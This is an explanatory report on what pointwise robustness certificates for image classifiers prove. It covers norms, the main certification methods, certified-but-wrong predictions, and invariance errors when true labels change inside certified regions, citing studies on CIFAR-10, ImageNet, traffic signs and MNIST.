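# What pointwise robustness certificates imply about a neural network's behavior on the whole input distribution

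## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer on a particular input and on every input close to it. Researchers produce such proofs mostly for image classifiers, programs that take an image and return one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Each certificate covers only one image and those close to it, but nearly all the images a classifier receives in use are new. A large set of certificates therefore proves less about the classifier's behaviour in use than it may seem to.

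Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A network computes a score for each class through many layers of simple arithmetic and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic, until the predictions fit a large collection of labelled images. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change a network's answer with an alteration too small for a person to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two research groups discovered this weakness independently a little over a decade ago.

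Many defences followed, and better attacks later broke a good number of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that one specific attack found no adversarial example. A certificate rules out every attack that changes the input by less than a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

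### Norms and balls

A program represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. Changing an image x into another image x' means adding some amount to each number, and a norm, written ‖x' − x‖, combines those amounts into one distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

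The ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square, as the survey *SoK* illustrates (Li, Xie and Li, 2020).

Cohen and colleagues note that in a photograph, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 allows every number in the image to change by at most one level. Interpreting a radius requires knowing its norm, and radii under different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.22, but the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.22 also contains images in which a single number has changed by 55 levels.

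### The definition, with and without a label

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier f returns on input x. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r, f(x') = f(x).

The ball in this statement is the certified region. The certified radius is the largest r for which a method has proved the statement. The true distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction may be larger, because most methods underestimate it.

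The formula contains the classifier's prediction twice and the true label not at all. By true label this report means the class that a competent human, or the definition of the task, would assign to the input, whatever the network returns. Much of the literature builds that label into the definition. Li and colleagues do so, and so do Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. With y for the true label of x, their property reads

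for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r, f(x') = y.

The labelled statement differs from the unlabelled one only by adding the claim that f(x) = y. It includes this claim because x lies in its own ball, at distance zero. Conversely, if the unlabelled statement holds and f(x) = y, replacing f(x) with y gives the labelled statement. Checking whether f(x) = y requires no proof technique, only running the classifier once and comparing its answer with a supplied label.

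The same split appears in the formulas that people use in practice. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) gives a certified radius that contains a factor equal to 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 when it does not, so a misclassified input gets radius zero by convention. Without this factor, the formula gives an unlabelled certificate, and the radius at a misclassified input is often well above zero.

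### An example by hand

For example, a classifier with two inputs might return class A when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is positive and class B otherwise. Its weights are w = (3, 4) and its offset is b = −10. The boundary between the classes is a straight line, and the ℓ2 distance from any point x to that line is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

At x = (4, 2) the sum is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the prediction is A. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the distance to the line is 10/5 = 2. No move shorter than 2 can reach the line, so the certificate holds for every radius below 2. No larger radius can be certified, because the point (2.8, 0.4) is on the line and exactly 2 away. Under the ℓ∞ norm the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is about 1.43, because an attacker can lower both inputs by the full amount at once.

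The calculation did not use the true label of (4, 2). If that label is A, the point is certified correct. If it is B, the labelled statement already fails at the centre of the ball, but the unlabelled certificate still holds with the same radius, so the point is certified wrong.

### How to certify a neural network

A deep network has no such distance formula. Researchers use four main approaches instead.

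Exact search expresses the question of whether the ball contains an input with a different prediction as a system of constraints for a solver. With enough time, the solver returns either a proof that there is no such input or a counterexample. A verifier that always returns one or the other is called complete. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

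Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It takes a range for each input number and computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the prediction is the same for all inputs in the starting ranges. The computed ranges include every value that can occur, but they are too wide. Suppose two units both carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up over the layers, so the method may fail to certify an input whose prediction is in fact stable. Such a verifier is called incomplete, and its failure to certify an input is not evidence that an adversarial example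 exists.

The best current tools combine the two ideas by splitting the problem into smaller cases where the ranges are too wide, then bounding each case separately. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the yearly contest for such tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A typical task consists of a network, an image, a radius and a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time returns no verdict. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with case splitting. One of the hard benchmarks has two deliberately small vision transformers, about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and 100 seconds per image.

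Lipschitz bounds provide another way to compute a certificate. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves its list of class scores by at most L times that distance. The smallest change in the scores that overturns a prediction lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by half the gap each, which moves the scores by the gap divided by √2. Under the ℓ2 norm, the prediction is therefore safe within a radius of gap / (L√2). With L = 1 and top scores of 3.1 and 1.7, that is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. For an ordinary network, the easy estimate of L, a product of one factor per layer, is so large that the radii are nearly useless. Researchers therefore design networks whose L is 1 by construction and train them to keep the gap wide. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to models of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection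 of photographs.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier itself. It takes any base network, adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the input many times over, and returns the class that the network outputs most often. The certificate belongs to this smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it. In the two-class case, if the base network returns the winning class on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed prediction is constant within the ℓ2 radius

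R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that return the winning class on a share p of noisy copies of x, the one that loses that class fastest as the input moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. After a move of length d, this classifier returns the winning class on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of noisy copies, which stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument assumes nothing about the base network, so it works for networks of any size.

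Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to obtain a lower confidence bound on p. When the bound did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained from naming a class. The finite sample also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p is slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

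Randomized smoothing is the only one of the four methods whose certificates carry a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues set it at 99.9%, which means that for any given input, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. This probability is over the random noise draws, not over images. Exact search, bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds are deterministic, so their certificates hold with certainty if the software is sound, which is not always the case. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found exploitable faults in an earlier certification program and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof of its code.

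### Test images and live inputs

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two occasions for certifying a trained network, and the label plays a different role in each.

Before deployment, developers run the certifier on test images with known labels. They can check whether f(x) = y for each image, so they can make the labelled statement. The fraction of images that pass is the certified accuracy, which is the main result usually reported in the field. Speed matters little at this stage, so a few minutes per image may be acceptable.

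At run time an input arrives without a label, so only the unlabelled statement can be checked. The procedure of Tobler and colleagues computes in advance a bound on how fast the gap between any two class scores can change. For each new prediction, it then checks whether the winning score leads every other score by more than the corresponding bound times the radius. This check uses only the scores, the stored bounds and the radius, so it needs no label. If the check fails, the system can abstain or pass the case to a person.

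A run-time certificate still gives real protection. Suppose an attacker moved a clean image by at most r, and the system certifies the image it received at radius r. Mangal and colleagues prove that the attack did not change the classifier's output, because the clean image lies inside the certified region and would have received the same class. That class may still be wrong for the clean image.

Certifying live inputs also requires speed, which favours Lipschitz networks. Massena and colleagues use such networks to assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They certify a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in under a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

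### Four separate claims

Discussions of certified networks tend to run together four claims about a classifier f and an input x:

- Stable at x: f(x') = f(x) for every x' in the certified region.
- Correct at x: f(x) is the true label of x.
- Correct throughout the region: for every x' in the certified region, f(x') is the true label of x' itself.
- Correct across the data distribution: when inputs come at random from the data distribution, the probability distribution that is assumed to generate inputs and their labels, f returns the true label with high probability.

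A certificate at x proves only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around x. If the true label of x is known, we can also tell whether the prediction at x is correct. Concluding that the network is correct throughout the ball requires the further assumption that every input in the ball has the same true label as x. Analyzing the network cannot establish this assumption, because it is a fact about the task. Mangal and colleagues state it explicitly in their theorem on test-set certification.

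Correctness across the distribution is a claim about images that nobody has certified or labelled, so inferring it from a finite set of certificates requires a statistical argument about how the test images were chosen. Correctness also does not imply stability, because a network can classify nearly every photograph it receives correctly and still have an adversarial example close to each one.

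## Certificates around wrong predictions

Stability does not imply correctness. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has a valid certificate for every input, at every radius and under every norm, because no change to an image can change its answer. The CIFAR-10 test set has equally many images of each of its ten classes, so this classifier is stable on 100% of the images but correct only on the 10% that show cats.

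Only a constant classifier can keep its robustness radius above a fixed minimum at every input. If a classifier gives two inputs different classes, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and inputs near that change have a radius close to zero. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore rejects a minimum radius at every input as a definition of robustness, and proposes measuring how often a classifier is both accurate and robust on the same input. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the constant classifier to argue that a network can be too insensitive to changes in its input as well as too sensitive.

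Certified accuracy counts only inputs whose predictions are both certified and correct, but a constant classifier still scores on every input from the class it predicts. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), language models sort network traffic into normal use and several kinds of attack. On a test set with three equally common classes, a model not trained on noisy data reached a certified accuracy of 33.3%. A constant classifier would score exactly one third on this set, at every radius. The paper calls one third the random baseline, but a model that guessed afresh for each noisy copy would score close to zero, because no class would win more than half of the votes. When certified accuracy is close to the share of the most common class, it may show only that the model is insensitive to its input.

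### The nearest change of class

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class but does not show whether the current prediction is correct. They therefore object to describing a certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, as researchers often do.

If a prediction is wrong, the nearest change of class may correct it. The linear classifier in the previous section returned class A at the point (4, 2), with a radius of 2. If the true label is B there and nearby, the shortest move that changes the answer also corrects it. If an attacker has already altered an image, the nearest change of class may lead back to the true class or to another wrong one, and the radius alone is not enough to tell which. Cullen and colleagues add that many academic papers can overlook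 this because they assume the true class is known, which it is not in a deployed system.

By their Theorem 1, a certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so its existence does not by itself show whether anyone has attacked x. The supporting example is a smoothed constant classifier, for which the same class wins 75% of the noisy copies of every input. The randomized smoothing formula then gives every input the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(0.75) or about 0.67σ, so the certificates cannot help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

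The theorem concerns what can happen, so a single example is enough to prove it. If an attacker can move inputs by at most ε, a certificate of that size still rules out that the attack changed the prediction, as Cullen and colleagues accept. Wrong predictions might also receive certificates less often than correct ones. Cullen and colleagues mention that altered images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a class boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. How often certificates fall on wrong predictions therefore has to be measured.

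### Four possible outcomes

On labelled test images, a certifier and a classifier together produce four outcomes:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Certified at radius r** | Certified correct | Certified wrong |
| **Not certified at radius r** | Correct, stability unproved | Wrong, stability unproved |

Most papers report two numbers, ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both classified correctly and certified. Subtracting it from ordinary accuracy gives the share classified correctly but not certified, and subtracting ordinary accuracy from 100% gives the share classified incorrectly. But the share of wrong predictions that are certified can't be calculated from these two numbers.

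A person who relies on certificates at run time needs exactly that division. The chance that a certified prediction is correct, estimated on the test set, is

certified correct / (certified correct + certified wrong).

Let c be the classifier's ordinary accuracy and let a be its certified accuracy. The share of inputs with wrong but certified predictions can be anything from 0 to 1 − c, so the chance that a certified prediction is correct can be anything from a/(a + 1 − c) to 1. The lower end of this range is at most c, because a is at most c. The two usual accuracy figures therefore aren't enough to show that certified predictions are more reliable than the classifier's predictions in general.

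*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which studies attacks that alter one small area of an image, reports a certified ratio, the share of all images that receive a certificate, whether the prediction is right or wrong. It also measures how many of the wrongly classified images pass without a warning. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports the share of certified predictions that are correct, counting a predicted angle as correct if it is within 10° of the true one. That share was near 100% for every method, including one whose certified accuracy had fallen to 2%. A method can score high on this measure by certifying very few predictions, so the measure should be reported together with the certified ratio.

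Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give certified ratios and certified accuracies for two smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, at several ℓ2 radii. One is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The other is a vision transformer that receives its images through a denoising model. Subtraction fills in the whole table at radius 0.5, with an extra row for images on which no class had a proven majority of the votes:

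| Share of ImageNet test images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Certified correct | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| Certified wrong | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| Not certified, correct | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Not certified, wrong | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| No proven majority | 21.2% | 8.2% |

The vision transformer has higher certified accuracy than the ResNet, but it also has more than twice as many certified wrong predictions. About 13% of the ResNet's certified predictions are wrong, compared with about 25% of the transformer's, a difference that certified accuracy alone does not show.

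### Certificates as evidence: traffic signs

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) studied the question most directly in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. They asked whether a certificate could indicate that a prediction is correct when no label is available, and counted certified correct and certified wrong predictions separately.

The researchers trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs. Two were fully connected, with 210 and 610 units, and reached about 85% accuracy. The other two shared a convolutional design with 4,852 units and reached 92.7% with ordinary training and 90.8% with training on adversarial examples. The researchers then used GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that propagates bounds through the network on graphics processors. For each of the 4,800 test images, they tried to prove that the predicted class,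 right or wrong, was stable within an ℓ∞ ball, at each of 400 radii between 0 and 0.2.

Requiring even a small certified radius removed a far larger share of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones. Franco and colleagues put the reduction at about 75% for wrong predictions and 11% for correct ones. In their numerical example, which has the same proportions, wrong predictions fall from 8% to 2% of the test set and correct ones fall from 90% to 80%.

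The convolutional network with ordinary training shows what this means for a user. At a radius near 0.003, about 75% of all test images were certified correct and about 1% were certified wrong. The accuracy among certified images is then

75 / (75 + 1) ≈ 98.7%,

compared with 92.7% on the whole test set. These shares are approximate, and the result is sensitive to the smaller one: with 2% certified wrong it would be 97.4%. Either way, a certificate made an error considerably less likely.

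The filter leaves the remaining 24% of images without a certificate. The network classifies most of these correctly (about 17.7% of all images) and the rest wrongly (about 6.3%). A system that abstained on all of them would give up nearly three correct answers for each error it avoided.

The radius is also smaller than one brightness level, which is about 0.0039. A ball of radius 0.003 around an image from an ordinary file contains no other image that the file format can store, so the certificate gives no protection against an attacker who has to submit ordinary image files. It is useful here only for separating predictions with some margin from predictions with almost none.

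That margin probably explains most of the effect. When a network misclassifies a familiar kind of image, the scores of the top two classes are often close together, and a small change to the input can reverse their order. For a Lipschitz network, the certified radius is exactly the gap between the top two scores divided by a constant. Ranking predictions by certified radius therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score gap, and the certificate adds no information about correctness beyond the scores. For other networks and verifiers the two rankings can differ, and the counts from the traffic-sign study are not enough to determine which one better predicts correctness.

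The strength of the association varied among the networks. Franco and colleagues measured it by the area under a curve that compares the certified shares of correct and wrong predictions as the radius changes. This area is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% would mean no association. It was 87.7% for the convolutional network trained on adversarial examples, 85.7% for its ordinary counterpart and 75.8% for the larger fully connected network.

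Certificates are weaker evidence of a correct prediction on ImageNet than in the traffic-sign example, where about 14% of the wrong predictions received one. Using a vision transformer at radius 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 41% of the images without a correct answer. The datasets, norms and methods all differ, so it is hard to say which explains the gap. Requiring a larger radius makes a certificate stronger evidence. Among certified predictions, the transformer's accuracy rises from about 65% at radius 0 to 75% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.75.

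An older experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With only 100 noisy copies per ImageNet image, their smoothed classifier was right on 65% of the images, wrong on 23%, and abstained on 12%. Most of the abstentions were on images that the classifier would have got wrong with more copies. Abstention therefore removed errors disproportionately, but about 26% of the answers the classifier gave were still wrong.

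On familiar data, a certificate can be evidence that a prediction is correct, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on the network, the task and the radius, and measuring it requires labelled data. Unfamiliar kinds of images need separate treatment because Franco and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks can easily certify inputs far from their training data.

### Images altered to receive a certificate

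All of these measurements used images that nobody had chosen for their certificates, but an attacker can choose them for that reason. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can alter an image so that it still looks natural but gets a wrong label and a large certificate. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels a picture of black swans as hooks and certifies the label.

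On CIFAR-10, the altered images had a larger mean certified radius than the natural ones at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the means were 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the means were about the same at σ = 0.25 (0.31 and 0.30), but the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, the ImageNet experiments covered only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each image, so searching more classes might have produced larger radii.

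Ghiasi and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that makes networks easier to certify by bound propagation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, these networks correctly classified and certified about 28% of natural images. They gave a wrong label with a certificate to about 33% of the altered images. Certified wrong predictions on altered images were thus somewhat more common than certified correct predictions on natural images.

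The certificates are still valid, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the prediction is constant inside the certified region. The original image lies outside that region because the alterations, though hardly noticeable to a viewer, are larger than the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certificates should be used with care as an indicator that a label is correct.

The result limits what one can infer from the traffic signs. There, a certificate was evidence that the prediction was correct, because the network's natural errors tend to have small margins. An attacker who looks for errors with large margins removes that association. In the CIFAR-10 results the association even reverses, with altered images having larger certified radii on average than unaltered ones. The rate of certified but wrong predictions on ordinary test images therefore predicts the rate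 among ordinary inputs, but is weak evidence of the rate under attack.

### "Safe", "verified" and "robust"

The distinction between stability and correctness is simple, but it keeps getting lost, partly because of the words used to describe stability. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) begins with self-driving cars and calls for techniques that can "verify the correctness of their decisions", but then defines a decision as safe if the network assigns the same class throughout a region around the input. The formal definition compares the network's output at each point in the region with its output at the centre, and doesn't include the true label. A network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit throughout the region therefore meets the definition.

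The same shift affects the method's guarantee. Huang and colleagues state that their search is guaranteed to find a misclassification in the region if there is one. But the search looks for a change of class, so if the network gives the same wrong class everywhere in the region, the search finds nothing even though every point is misclassified. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats both the definition and the guarantee.

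Huang and colleagues say that they study the invariance of individual decisions rather than the probability of misclassification, which they describe as the traditional measure of correctness. They also assume that all points in the region have the same true class. Even then, invariant predictions are correct only if the prediction at the centre is correct, and the term "safe" does not include that condition.

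Test sets come with labels, which makes it easy to forget that a certificate can surround a wrong prediction. A program that computes certified accuracy discards misclassified images before anyone sees their radii. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that this calculation checks correctness only at the centre of each region and consistency elsewhere, so it ignores the possibility that the true label changes within the region. Deployed systems are then also called "certified", although their predictions are not checked against labels.

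Other words can also be mistaken for claims that a prediction is correct. Cohen and colleagues call a prediction "accurate" when it matches the class that the smoothed classifier would return if it used many more noisy copies of the input, and "correct" when it matches the label. In their experiment, the predictions for 23% of ImageNet images were wrong but accurate in this sense. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that a certified prediction can be used safely, by which they mean that it is safe with respect to small perturbations. In the same paper, a quarter of the transformer's certified predictions at radius 0.5 are wrong.

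*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls a classifier "adversarially robust" in a region if its prediction is constant there, and "robustly correct" if the prediction is constant and equal to the label. The clearest recent statement of this distinction is in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues, who note that research communities use the terms inconsistently. Under their definition, certification establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it "remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood of x". They add that the model would need access to the true answer at prediction time to certify correctness, and that no current method comes close to providing this.

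### The reply from defenders of certification

Many researchers who work on certificates would accept everything above but not consider it an objection. In their view, certificates are meant to guarantee that predictions are stable, not to detect errors or replace accuracy. The standard measure, certified accuracy, already counts a prediction only if it is both correct and certified.

Cullen and colleagues consider two related replies. The first is that a certificate improves security even if it does not make a system completely secure. They agree, but think that the language of guarantees can create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect other protections. The second is that the methods are still research tools for technical users, so researchers are not responsible for what the public expects. They answer that people without technical training may eventually have to rely on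 claims about certificates, and that even experts need to know the limits of those claims. They rely mostly on argument and analogy, comparing certificates with privacy guarantees, which could become mere advertising if a system's makers are not open about how it works. They call for studies of how users understand certificates, and until such studies exist, the size of the problem is unknown.

The defenders are right about the mathematics and about test-set scores, but their reply is less convincing for certificates issued at run time. The user then sees a prediction and a radius but no label. Because the user already knows that this input is certified, they need the share of certified predictions that are correct, rather than certified accuracy, which is the chance that an input will be both certified and correct.

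With little extra work, researchers could also run the certifier on misclassified test images and publish the certified ratio next to certified accuracy. Dividing certified accuracy by the certified ratio would estimate how often certified predictions are correct, for inputs that resemble the test set and have not been altered to mislead the classifier.

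## When the true label changes inside the certified region

A classifier can label an image correctly, have a valid certificate there, and still misclassify other images in the certified region if they belong to another class. Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 3 correctly, and a certificate guarantees that it returns "3" for every image within distance r of the original. If someone can turn the 3 into a legible 5 with a change smaller than r, the network must return "3" for that 5.

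### The constant-label premise

A labelled certificate proves that the network is correct throughout the ball only if every input there has the same true label as the centre. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this condition as a subtle assumption of the usual formulation.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail near an input it classifies correctly. In a sensitivity error, a small change to the input alters the prediction but not the true label. In an invariance error, a small change gives the input a different true label, but the prediction stays the same. Changes that make an image unreadable do not count as invariance errors, because the resulting image has no true label.

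A certificate around a correctly classified image guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball. This rules out sensitivity errors there, but it also means the network makes an invariance error on any input in the ball whose true class differs from the image's.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives the simple example of a digit classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to its network. If the original pixels are all 0 or 1, no ℓ∞ change below 0.5 affects the network's input, so the prediction is certified up to that radius without any analysis of the network. But a change of 0.4 can fade old pen strokes from 1 to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4. A person may then see a different digit, even though the rounded image keeps all of the old strokes and none of the new ones.

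### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often such changes are possible on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust at large radii. One network they tested, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, has a certified accuracy of 87% on the test set at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

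The researchers drew 100 random test images and altered them with a program that did not use any of the networks under test. For each image, the program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match. It also tried copies of these that were rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared or resized, since such adjustments rarely change which digit a person sees. It then moved the test image towards the match, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in one experiment and 0.4 in another. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

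Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with an equal number of untouched ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone agreed on the label for each of 98 of the 100 untouched images, so disagreement about ordinary digits can't explain the results.

| Largest change to a pixel | Label changed, altered by program | Label changed, altered by hand |
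|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the 100 images that the program altered at 0.4, the certified network returned the original test label 96% of the time but matched the people's label on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched the people's label on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. As one would expect from a network that almost never changes its answer, it was wrong on nearly every image that people had relabelled.

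The proof is still mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but it would be a mistake to read 87% as the share of test images around which the network is right. If an editor can change the true class of 88% of test images within a radius of 0.4, at most about 12% can be both certified correct at that radius and free of invariance errors within it. This limit applies to every network, because it depends only on the images and the people. A more skilful editor could only lower it. With 50 images, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

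Training networks for robustness made them agree with people less often. When changes of size 0.3 led people to relabel an image, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against attacks of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement fell as the radius rose. Rotating and shifting the training images helped somewhat, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary one.

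Such a network can still score well on a test set, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small model of the data. The feature x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The feature x₂ is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in a cleaned-up dataset it might match the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ is then 99% accurate, and no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 can alter its output. A change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true class. Certified accuracy at radius 0.99 is therefore 99%, yet every correctly classified input has an invariance error within that radius. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like x₂, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but does not make a digit an 8.

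### Why no single radius is enough

A smaller certified radius avoids invariance errors but covers fewer changes to the input. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of another true class. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the certified region contains an invariance error. If it is smaller, the network may still make sensitivity errors on harmless changes larger than ε*(x), because the certificate does not cover them.

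Such harmless changes exist whenever the norm is misaligned with the task, meaning that some inputs of the same class as x are farther from x than some inputs of another class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of that size is imperceptible. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and altered colour saturation can each reach an ℓ∞ size of 240/255 and leave the fruit recognisable. Another change of the same size gives the image a different class, so no ℓ∞ ball around the photograph can include the harmless changes and exclude this one.

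One remedy is to use a distance that matches the true labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They call a distance aligned with the task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, the nearest example to any new input has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance to 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes.

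The lemma concerns a distance under which every picture of a dog must be closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. It shows that researchers can't expect to find a distance that removes both kinds of error at every radius without solving the original task. A certificate assumes only that the ball around one image stays within that image's class, and an ordinary norm can satisfy this at a small enough radius. The lemma therefore doesn't show that small certified regions contain invariance errors.

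Attempts to define better distances run into this problem. Some researchers compute distance with a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues note that attackers can fool these networks too. Their proposal measures how far a change moves an image toward other classes, relative to how far the image can move in those directions before its class changes. The exact version requires the true label of every input. The practical version estimates the directions from labelled training images, so its accuracy is limited by that estimate.

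### The distance between classes

One defense of the usual radii is that images of different classes are far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim et al., 2024) repeated the measurement and added CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The last column below is half the smallest distance, the radius at which balls around the two closest images of different classes would begin to touch.

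| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. In every row, balls of the usual radius around images of different classes do not overlap, although they nearly do for CIFAR-100.

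Yang and colleagues also prove that if all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and keeps its prediction within radius r of every input. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a move shorter than r, it is still less than r from class y and more than r from every other class, so the prediction remains y. The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classes are separated this way, contrary to what many researchers had claimed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the separation in datasets rather than in the data distribution, so their measurements do not guarantee a perfect classifier for new images.

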